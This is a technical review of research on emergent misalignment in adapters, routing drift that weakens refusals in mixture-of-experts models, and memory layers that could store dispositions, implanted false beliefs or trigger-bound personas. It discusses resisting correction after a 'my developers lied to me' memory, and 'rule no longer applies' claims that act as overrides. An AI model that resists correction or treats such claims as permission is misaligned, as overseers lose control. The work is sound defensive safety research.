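In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier studies suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They ran this cycle with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

Risky advice misaligned the model in both set-ups. About 40 examples of safe advice then appeared to reverse the change, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the corrected model again.

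This is good evidence that the earlier resistance was an artefact, but it does not show that the misalignment was one too. Rao and colleagues write that both misalignment and realignment are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data, but their length experiment mostly concerns realignment. They reproduced the original effect at both ranks and say that their results do not mean it is absent. Turner and colleagues had reported a link between sudden turns in the adapter's weights and the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues did not find this link consistently, so a developer could not rely on such turns as a warning.

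Another study makes it less likely that the effect is limited to AI-written text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry answers people had posted on a public question site. Training on the most down-voted answers made models broadly misaligned, and training on the most up-voted ones also did, but to a lesser degree. A module that learns from ordinary human writing could therefore pick up misalignment that nobody planted.

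In these runs, which all used adapters, misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but no run learned the material equally well with much less misalignment. This seems to conflict with the rank comparison, in which the rank-64 adapter had both the lower loss and less misalignment. The data may explain the difference, since there are fewer harmless ways to fit openly risky advice than insecure code.

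Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained adapters on harmful answers covering three subjects and four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarising. The resulting misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring is more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising a medical text. A safety test that covers every subject but only one kind of request could therefore miss much of the misalignment.

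### Several kinds of misalignment

Nearly all these rates come from the same eight questions, or slightly larger sets, scored as a single number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and help with dangerous requests. It uses 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, if r is the rate before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

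Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. A rise from 0% to 20% adds the same number of bad answers but gives only 0.2.

The researchers trained rank-32 adapters for eight models on 13 datasets. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the last column showing the change on three tests of ability:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Ability (points) |
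|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Adapters of the same rank had very different effects, from almost none in Qwen3.8-27B to a large shift in Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability rather than a changed disposition. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because of where its adapters were placed. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and in the other 48 the adapters did not change the parts that combine information across tokens. If so, an adapter's position can matter more than its rank.

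Scores on the traditional eight questions track the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. They are much worse at showing which behaviours have changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions across the models, but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

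This makes Drake and Eberstadt's 0.3% for full fine-tuning less reassuring. Their main comparison used the same eight questions, so a fully fine-tuned model could have become more deceptive or prejudiced without raising that figure. EMERGE can't show whether this happened, because its experiments used only one adapter rank and no full fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals. Rao and colleagues saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, even though their models gave misaligned answers to harmless questions. Drake and Eberstadt found that an adapter trained on secure code shifted the chat model's activations further against the refusal direction than one trained on insecure code, yet caused almost no broad misalignment.

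### Whether a smaller module is safer

Smaller modules are not reliably safer, and there is too little evidence to conclude that they are generally riskier. Training on openly harmful advice misaligned Qwen2.5-32B about as much with rank-32 adapters as with full fine-tuning. When the same model was trained on insecure code, the smaller updates were riskier once they had learned the task, but this has not held across model sizes. In contrast, Cao and colleagues found that Llama lost fewer refusals when trained with an adapter than with full fine-tuning.

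Very small modules have one simple safety advantage in that they may fail to learn. The rank-1 adapter that learned nothing at the lowest learning rate also caused no misalignment. But this protection disappears as soon as the module becomes useful, and the maths results show that this can take very little capacity when the model already has the ability. Having few trainable weights limits the number of new facts a module can store much more than it limits which of the model's existing characters the module can bring out.

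## Mixture-of-experts models: safety-relevant experts and changes in routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token through only a few of the model's experts. An update that changes these choices can weaken refusals by routing tokens away from the experts that used to produce them, even if those experts' weights stay frozen.

### How the layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a block's single feed-forward layer with N parallel ones, the experts. The router is usually a matrix with one row, wᵢ, for each expert. For a token with the vector x, the layer computes a score for each expert, keeps the set K of the k highest scores, and adds up the outputs of those experts:

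rᵢ = wᵢ·x

gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), with j running over K

y = Σᵢ gᵢ FeedForwardᵢ(x), with i running over K

Some models apply softmax to all N scores before choosing the top k, so unselected experts still take up part of the total weight. A memory slot resembles a tiny expert that always returns the same vector.

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several such models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for each token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights process any one token.

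### Training a few experts or adding new ones

The simplest way to confine learning in a mixture-of-experts model is to train only the experts that a new task uses most. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024), a model trained this way had an average general-ability score of 61.5. Training the shared weights as well lowered the score to 60.3, and training all the experts too lowered it to 58.8. *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (2025) also gives a score of 58.8 for full fine-tuning, compared with 62.4 for the original model. The largest loss was in following instructions, where the score fell from 42.5 to 34.2.

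A developer can also leave the old experts unchanged and add a new one. *DEMix Layers* (2021) did this for new kinds of text, starting each new expert as a copy of a related one. The expert for COVID-19 research papers, for example, began as a copy of the medical expert. Each new expert made up about 10% of the model's weights and improved the model's predictions on the new text without worsening its predictions on the old text.

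In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) combined experts that different organisations could train without sharing data. They started with a public model of 7 billion weights. For each private dataset, they built a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers. They froze one copy and the attention layers, then trained the other copy and its router row on 50 billion tokens. They combined the resulting models by placing all the experts side by side and stacking their router rows into one matrix.

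The frozen public expert gives the new experts a common reference during training. With it, the model averaged 46.7 over 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 without it. But training compares each new expert only with the public one, not with the other new experts. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias to each new expert's score, so the model uses that expert only when it fits the text clearly better.

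Combining experts prevented much of the forgetting caused by training on one dataset. A model that continued pretraining on code alone fell from 55.9 to 29.5 on the MMLU knowledge exam. The combined model, with eight experts, scored 60.4 on MMLU and raised the average coding score from 1.1 to 17.2. These tests cover knowledge, reasoning, code and writing, but not refusals.

### Adding experts during post-training

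Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended this approach to post-training and did measure safety. They started from a chat model with 7 billion weights and added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. After combining the experts, they trained only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning examples from all the domains. Higher scores in the table are better:

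| Experts | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| Maths added | 57.9 | 20.2 | 43.4 | 69.5 |
| Code added | 58.5 | 48.1 | 38.5 | 72.4 |
| Tool use added | 56.5 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 74.9 |
| Safety added | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |

The model kept nearly all of its new maths and coding ability as later experts were added. Its chat score fell by about ten points, although the model still contained a frozen copy of the released model's feed-forward layers. The safety score rose even before Morrison and colleagues added the safety expert, probably because they mixed general assistant examples into every expert's training.

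A two-expert model trained only on maths examples during supervised fine-tuning scored 15.7 on chat and 43.2 on safety, both below the released model. With general examples mixed in, it scored 40.9 and 72.7. Training on code or tool-use examples alone raised the safety score above the released model's but roughly halved the chat score, so these models may have become worse at carrying out requests of any kind.

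The new learning was also less confined than in FlexOlmo. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored only 20.3 on its own task, compared with 46.4 when training could also change the model's input and output layers. For reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues unfroze all the shared weights and later averaged them across the experts. The final model scored 94.0 on safety, only slightly higher than the 93.1 scored by a model trained on the new domains in sequence without separate experts.

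### How a new expert displaces an old one

Suppose a layer has three experts. Expert A helps the model refuse dangerous requests, B handles chemistry and C handles general text. At the last token of a request for help poisoning someone, A scores 1.5, B scores 2.0 and C scores 0.5. If the layer uses every expert, softmax gives A a weight of 0.33, B 0.55 and C 0.12.

A developer now adds expert D, trained on a company's chemical catalogue, and leaves the other experts and their router rows unchanged. D scores 2.5 on the same token and receives a weight of 0.47. The weights of A, B and C fall to 0.17, 0.29 and 0.06. In general, adding an expert with weight p multiplies every older weight by 1 − p.

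The change is more abrupt if the layer uses only the top two experts. Before the addition, it used B and A, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Afterward, it uses D and B. A comparison of the files would show that A is intact, but the model no longer uses it for this token.

The developer can prevent this with a negative bias. Subtracting 1.2 from D's score lowers it to 1.3, so the layer again uses B and A. If softmax covers only the selected experts, their weights return to exactly 0.62 and 0.38. If it covers all four experts, D still reduces A's weight from 0.33 to 0.26, even though the layer doesn't use D's output.

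Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, observed this kind of displacement in image classifiers. An existing method added experts as new classes of image arrived, and the router began sending images from old classes to the new experts. To prevent this, they recorded the average routing for each old class and penalised departures from it, with a target weight of zero for every expert added later. In the example above, the target for A, B, C and D would be (0.33, 0.55, 0.12, 0).

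For each class, the method stores the mean and variance of the vectors that reach each router, rather than old images, and draws artificial vectors from that distribution to calculate the penalty. A second penalty discourages the model from sending too much of the current task to a few experts, because the first penalty alone might leave new experts underused. On a sequence of ten tasks from ImageNet-R, final accuracy was 75.2% with neither penalty, 78.6% with the routing penalty and 79.4% with both.

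### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Displacing one expert would matter more if refusals depended heavily on a few experts. Lai and colleagues tested this by switching off small groups of experts that they had linked to refusals. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off 12 of the 6,144 experts lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three other models, switching off between two and five experts lowered it by about 20 to 22 percentage points.

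The choice of experts mattered, since switching off 15 experts chosen by a less careful method lowered the Qwen model's refusal rate by only 7 points. But even with the 12 most important experts switched off, the model refused most harmful requests, so other parts of it must also support refusal.

*RASET* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that routing mostly follows the topic of a request, and that a model's safety can change while its routing stays almost the same. The evidence therefore does not suggest that a router simply sends harmful requests to a separate group of refusing experts, and the weights inside the experts matter as well. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training can appear to succeed by changing which experts the model uses instead of correcting the experts responsible for unsafe answers.

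### Measuring safety routing drift

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. They call this change safety routing drift and define it as a KL divergence:

d(x) = KL(p₀(x)‖p(x)) = Σᵢ p₀,ᵢ(x) ln[p₀,ᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x)]

Here x is a harmful request, p₀ is the softmax of the released model's router scores over all the experts, and p is the corresponding softmax for the fine-tuned model. Both use the scores at the last token of the request.

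Suppose the released router gives three experts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned one gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The drift is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.28.

Kim and colleagues tracked the drift during training in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They trained each model separately on 5,500 general-instruction examples from Alpaca and on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. They measured harmfulness as the percentage of answers to harmful requests that another model judged unsafe.

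Drift and harmfulness rose together during training, with a strong and statistically significant correlation. Both also rose with the harmless Alpaca data, though much less than with the mixed data. A developer could therefore disturb the routing of harmful requests without training on any. But the correlation alone is weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers, since almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with harmfulness.

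### Penalising the drift

A stronger test is to hold the routing steady and see whether refusals survive. The method that Kim and colleagues propose, SafeMoE, adds a penalty for drift:

loss = task loss + average of KL(softmax(r₀/τ)‖softmax(r/τ))

The average covers a set of harmful requests and all the model's layers. The vector r₀ holds the router scores of the released model, and r holds those of the model in training. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. For example, two experts with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 when τ is 0.5.

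SafeMoE calculates how the released model routes 100 harmful requests once, before training starts. It then alternates between ordinary training and short rounds of correcting the routing, by default once per pass through the data. This added about 2% to the training time. Unlike replay, the penalty doesn't require example refusals, because it uses only the model's routing of each request.

They tested it by training adapters on 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The tasks were summarising dialogues and writing database queries in the language SQL. The table gives the resulting harmfulness scores:

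| Training | OLMoE, summaries | OLMoE, SQL | Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Safety examples added | 46.0 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| Drift penalty | 5.0 | 17.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the harm in every case and reduced performance on the new task only slightly. OLMoE's summarising score was 48.9 with it and 49.3 without it, compared with 31.8 before training. The penalty also worked better than adding safety examples. On a second collection of harmful requests, OLMoE's harmfulness score after training on summaries was 79.7 without the penalty and 6.3 with it.

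Kim and colleagues then trained five larger models on 500 harmful examples alone. The harmfulness score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 2.0 to 84.0 with ordinary training but only to 7.0 with the penalty. Its score on a corrected version of MMLU fell from 85.4 to 77.5 with ordinary training and to 79.6 with the penalty, so the penalty protected refusals better than general knowledge. The other four models had harmfulness scores of 67.0 to 83.0 after ordinary training and 2.0 to 8.0 with the penalty.

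The penalty also worked when training could change every weight in OLMoE, including those of the experts that support refusals. Harmfulness reached 58.0 with ordinary training and 2.0 with the penalty. This is good evidence that keeping the routing steady helps, but the benefit may not come only from using the same experts. A router's scores depend on the activations that reach it, so the penalty also discourages changes to those activations on harmful requests and may work partly like distillation.

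These experiments measure harmful answers, task performance and general knowledge, but not unnecessary refusals. A harmless question about chemicals may be routed through mostly the same experts as a harmful one, so a developer would need to test both.

### Whether freezing the router is enough

Freezing the router's weights does not always prevent routing drift, because an update to other weights can change the router's input. If that input changes from x to x + δ, the score of expert i changes by wᵢ·δ, where wᵢ is the router's weight vector for that expert. Suppose the lowest-scoring selected expert scores 1.50 and the next expert scores 1.45. If δ lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, the second expert replaces the first.

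Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, tested a frozen router while training Qwen3-30B-A3B to forget hazardous knowledge. They compared the experts the model selected before and after training on text whose content it was supposed to retain:

routing stability = |S₀ ∩ S| / |S₀ ∪ S|

S₀ and S are the sets of experts selected before and after training. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. If a layer selects eight experts each time and six are in both sets, the score is 6/10, or 0.6.

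| Treatment of the router | Routing stability | Accuracy on retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 0.43 | 35% |
| Frozen | 0.57 | 32% |
| Constrained to preserve selections | 0.96 | 65% |

Freezing the router made its decisions only slightly more stable and did not help the model retain knowledge. The experts in earlier layers had changed, so the frozen routers in later layers received different inputs. The third method lets the router's weights change but projects out changes that would alter which experts it selects on the retained text. Training to forget is more disruptive than most updates, so freezing might work better when a module learns a few harmless facts.

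Small differences in a router's input can change which experts it selects, even when nobody trains the model. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that about 10% of routers selected different experts when the same text passed through the training software instead of the inference software. A developer who measures drift therefore needs a baseline like the one Kaplan used for refusals, taken from the unchanged model on the software that users will interact with.

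A developer who adds an expert cannot keep the whole router fixed, because the router must also score the new expert. Freezing the old rows preserves the old experts' scores for a given input, but the new expert can still outscore one of them, as in the example with expert D.

Changes in routing also affect what later training can repair. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that a token gives no direct gradient to an expert the router does not select for it. If harmful requests no longer reach an expert that used to support refusals, replaying those requests mainly trains other experts. The model may then have to learn to refuse without the old expert, even though that expert is still intact.

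### Long sequences of updates

Some studies have followed routing through a series of tasks, mostly in models that handle images. *PASs-MoE* (2026) compared routing on old tasks just after the model learned them with routing at the end of the series. The method whose routing drifted more also had lower final accuracy on the old tasks. *SAME* (2026) reports that drift was weak in early layers and stronger in deep ones, which suggests that a uniform penalty would restrict early layers too much and deep ones too little. Kim and colleagues likewise found more drift in OLMoE's upper layers, and penalising drift in only the upper half of the layers worked about as well as penalising it in all of them.

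In the longest sequence that Guo and colleagues tested, which had 20 tasks, their routing method finished with an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 75.1% for the next best method. This suggests that developers can keep routing useful over many additions. However, the tasks involved recognising images, and a small loss of accuracy there may not predict how refusals would change.

None of these studies measured refusals over a long series of updates to a mixture-of-experts language model. Kim and colleagues measured them after one round of fine-tuning, and Morrison and colleagues added only four experts, one of them trained specifically for safety. It is therefore unknown whether 100 harmful requests would keep the routing steady after hundreds of updates, or whether later experts would gradually displace those that support refusals.

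Even small displacements could add up. Suppose each new expert takes 10% of the weight on harmful requests when a developer adds it. After 20 additions, an original expert would keep 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its former weight. A developer could try to prevent this by combining the two penalties, giving every new expert a target weight of zero on harmful requests. But harmful and harmless requests often concern the same subjects, so this might also keep the model from using new knowledge on harmless requests. A useful test would measure refusals, unnecessary refusals and new learning after every addition.

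## Whether key-value memories can store dispositions as well as facts

The case for confinement also assumes that the module acquires no values of its own. This seems most plausible for a memory layer, whose slots look like a place to keep facts. But a slot's value is just a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, and nothing in the lookup restricts what that vector does. A memory could change a model's conduct in any of these ways:

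- A slot could directly promote a kind of output, such as insults or refusals.
- A set of slots could hold a conditional disposition, such as playing down a product's faults whenever the product comes up.
- A slot could hold a fact that changes what the model's existing values recommend. A pharmacist who learns that a prescription is forged will refuse to fill it, although her values are the same as before.

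### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Ordinary feed-forward layers already work much like memory layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the layer's output as a weighted sum of values:

FeedForward(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ

The keys kᵢ come from the layer's first matrix, the values vᵢ come from its second, and f is the non-linear step between them. A memory layer keeps only the few highest-scoring slots and makes their weights add up to 1, while a feed-forward layer does neither. The paper conjectures that each key responds to a pattern in the text, and that its value favours the tokens that usually follow that pattern. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) notes that gated feed-forward layers, which most newer models use, have the same form.

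A value can favour particular words because the model scores each next token t by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector eₜ. If the outputs of later layers don't change, a value v with weight m adds m(eₜ·v) to the token's score. Suppose m is 2, and eₜ·v is 1.5 for an insult and 0 for a neutral word. The insult's score rises by 3, so the ratio of its probability to the neutral word's becomes about 20 times as large.

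*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined value vectors that promote toxic text in GPT-2, an early language model. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made the model less toxic but hardly changed these vectors, and they could still produce toxic text. The drop in toxicity came from the combined effect of tiny changes throughout the model.

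Toxic language is a simple case because it is largely a matter of word choice. Deception has no distinctive vocabulary, so a value vector that favours certain words may not produce it. But value vectors can also represent more abstract things. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features that sparse autoencoders find, and a sparse autoencoder revealed the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

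Refusals also depend heavily on feed-forward layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. The table shows how many of 30 such requests the mixed model refused:

| Model family | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
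|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen | Feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | Feed-forward | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The difference may come partly from size, because the feed-forward layers in these models hold roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention layers. Adding more safety-trained layers also sometimes reduced refusals, so the layers do not contribute independently. The results make it plausible that a memory layer could hold part of a model's tendency to refuse, but Zong and colleagues copied billions of weights, far more than a typical memory update changes.

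### Which dispositions sparse memory fine-tuning would admit

No published experiment appears to have trained a disposition into memory slots and measured how far it spread. For now, the best guide to how far one would spread is the rule that chooses which slots to train, though it supports only an inference.

Politeness affects nearly every reply, so the model must read the slots that store it almost every time. If the model also reads those slots often on general text, TF-IDF ranks them low and sparse memory fine-tuning doesn't update them. A habit tied to one subject can be stored in slots that the model rarely reads on general text, which TF-IDF ranks high. The method should therefore be unlikely to make a model rude in general, but it could easily make the model rude about one football club.

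Some evidence from ordinary weights fits this reasoning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends on a small set of weights shared across subjects. When weights identified using one kind of harmful data were removed before any harmful training, training on another kind often caused less misalignment. If a memory layer also kept such a shared mechanism in widely read slots, TF-IDF would mostly protect it.

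But this protection depends on the background text, and Lin and colleagues used web pages. Suppose the model reads a slot at the start of every reply to a user, but in only 4 of 1,000 batches of web text. TF-IDF would treat that slot as being as specialised as one for British sitcoms, even though changing it could affect every conversation. Gupta and colleagues used assistant replies as background, which would make such a slot look common.

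Their KL rule gives less protection because it allows updates to slots that the model reads for all text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it keeps updating the same heavily read slots, which might explain why it sometimes damaged general knowledge more than TF-IDF did. This could also make general dispositions easier to write.

A general habit could also build up from many narrow ones. If a company's documents about 300 products all avoid mentioning faults, training might store that evasiveness separately in the slots for each product. No single update would look like a change of character, but the model would end up evasive about everything the company sells.

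A disposition tied to one context may spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers changed a model's default persona, then trained it to behave differently when a prompt began with a particular opening. The second behaviour spread to other prompts more than it did without the persona change. A safety test of one memory update may therefore not predict what the same update would do after several others.

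The depth of the memory layer may also matter. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spread further when training changed only earlier layers than when it changed only deeper ones, while flattery spread about equally in both cases. These results come from ordinary fine-tuning but give developers a reason to test memory layers at several depths.

### The closest experiments so far

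Researchers have trained memory tables on some tasks other than recalling facts, such as word inflection in Wu's experiment. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) added N-gram tables to frozen Qwen models and trained the tables to classify news stories or answer medical exam questions. A table contributes only when training used every row that a short sequence of tokens points to, and a learned gate scales the contribution.

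About 26% to 28% of tokens in text on the other subject still activated the memory. Its average contribution was only about 0.08% of the residual stream's size, yet the memory trained on news changed 7.55% of the model's answers to medical questions. Almost as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so accuracy only fell from 53.65% to 53.60%. An average score can stay nearly the same while a fair number of answers change, which would matter more if some of those answers were refusals. Hou and Wang also trained the gate and the matrices that process the table's output, so these effects did not come from the table's rows alone.

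Reinforcement learning would be a more direct way to put conduct into a memory. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, measured how far the gates of an N-gram memory opened before and after reinforcement learning. At one layer, the average opening on the first of two passes went from 0.000417 to 0.000416, so the model evidently did not come to rely more on its memory. But the gates were almost closed to begin with, and how far they open does not show whether the memory's contents changed.

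There is better evidence about what memory tables learn in pretraining. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the Engram memory table in a trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The table had mostly stored facts, while the rest of the model processed the passage it was given. But pretraining could change all the weights, so each kind of learning could be stored in whichever part of the model suited it best. Once a developer freezes the core weights, everything the model learns from new material has to go into the memory, even if a memory is poorly suited to storing it.

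### Facts that change what a model's values recommend

A memory that stores nothing but facts can still change conduct. Suppose a model helps with a security task only if the person asking is probably authorised. Let p be the probability that they are, and say that helping an authorised person is worth 1 and helping an intruder costs 9. The expected value of helping is then:

p − 9(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is −4, so the model should refuse. If the model gains a new memory that everyone using the system has passed a security check, p might rise to 0.95 and the value to 0.5, so the model should help, even though the values 1 and 9 have not changed. A real model's decisions can depend on its beliefs in the same way, even if it doesn't calculate anything like this.

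Key-value memories can store dispositions only if the model acts on a stored fact as well as repeating it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would act on false beliefs by training them into Llama 3.3 70B. One such belief was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained an adapter on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven. The belief also affected its answers about bakery safety rules and its estimates of bakery maintenance costs.

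Most of these beliefs survived a warning that the model had been trained on something false, and a four-turn debate with another model. Beliefs in absurd claims were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

It is uncertain whether memory slots would produce beliefs this deep. Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, which makes small targeted changes to feed-forward weights, and the edited models rarely applied the new facts beyond direct questions. Like AlphaEdit, sparse memory fine-tuning changes few weights, but it can train on varied documents, as Lin and colleagues did. Slocum and colleagues found that document variety was a main reason their own method worked.

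Experiments with N-gram tables give mixed results on whether a model can reason with stored facts. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, wrote personal facts into a few table rows without changing how the model processed other text. The model could then answer "who is my doctor" but not "where does my doctor work", unless Li had stored the second answer too. Li therefore kept each user's facts in the table and put the ability to reason about them in one adapter that all users shared. On average, this design answered indirect questions correctly 5.6 times as often as a separate adapter for each user.

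However, Cai and colleagues found that a frozen model could combine up to four facts that they had changed only in its table. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was nearly three times that of the best competing method. When it answered immediately, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Both results are probably because an N-gram table responds only to words in the text. Once the model has written the doctor's name, that name can retrieve the next fact. A false memory may therefore do more damage in a model that reasons at length before acting.

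Recall is also a poor test of whether a model can use a fact. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes disabling progressively more of a model's memory. Over a wide range of the amount disabled, the model could still recall individual facts but not combine them. A developer who only asks a model to repeat a new fact will not learn how far that fact affects its other decisions.

### When narrow facts change the whole persona

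Learning facts can also change a model's character, even when the facts give it no new reason to act differently under its existing values. In December 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a broad 19th-century persona, which was much weaker in open models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six such datasets in Betley's study, with effects that included a political slant.

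The names are not evidence that it is 1838. More likely, training strengthened a character the model had already learned, which is also the explanation proposed for emergent misalignment.

Clarke and colleagues reproduced the effect with adapters in smaller open models and found that it can depend on a trigger. After training only on old bird names requested by one named user, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts containing that user's name. Adding modern bird names requested by other users to the training data raised the rate to 71.9%, while the persona stayed rare in answers to anyone else. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learned from this contrast to link the persona to the user's name instead of to questions about birds.

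Training on the old bird names might have a much narrower effect with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model would not use most of the slots for a rare bird when answering a question about modern politics, so the 19th-century persona could spread to that answer only if training also changed slots the model does use for such questions. But TF-IDF favours slots that the model reads for the new material and not for general text, and an unusual user name probably has such slots. A memory might therefore be well suited to storing a persona that appears for one person and that ordinary safety tests never trigger. Nobody appears to have repeated the bird experiment with memory slots, although it would test both predictions.

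Reading the new material in advance does not reliably catch these effects. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues also cite a real case in which training data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

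### Three hard cases

"This user prefers blunt answers" is a fact about a person, but the model can use it only by changing how it behaves towards them. Lin and colleagues mention learning a preference from a single message as a possible use of their method. To be useful, the memory has to affect the model's answers on every subject the user raises, so it needs slots that the model reads throughout their conversations.

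Experiments with written notes suggest how such a preference about tone or rigour could become a bias in judgement. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users complained that uncritical feedback had let their mistakes through. The models wrote notes for later sessions, often turning the complaint into a standing rule. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without them.

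An operator can at least read a note and narrow its wording, whereas a memory slot has no text to edit and affects whatever inputs retrieve it. But a model may apply a written sentence more broadly than it would a small change to a few vectors, so the figures for notes may not apply to memory slots.

"My developers lied to me" is a claim about the past that may be true or false, and it could be dangerous without changing the model's values. A model that accepts correction because it trusts its developers could start to resist correction while remaining as committed to honesty as before. The claim is also hard for a model to check, so it is closer to the plausible falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted successfully than to a false law of gravity. Behavioural locality would offer little protection, because the model would be most likely to retrieve the memory when its developers instruct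 it. A developer would need to test whether the model still accepts being corrected or stopped.

"Rule 7 no longer applies" is worded as a fact but acts as a permission. If rule 7 comes from a company's refund policy, the memory is meant to store this kind of update. If it is one of the model's own safety rules, the sentence doesn't remove the trained refusal, but the model may treat it as a reason to make an exception. A filter that admits facts and blocks instructions could let the sentence through in both cases, because the wording is the same. The operator therefore also has to know which rule the sentence refers to, who had the authority to repeal it, and what the model does differently after learning it.

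## How long harmful writes last and whether they can be removed

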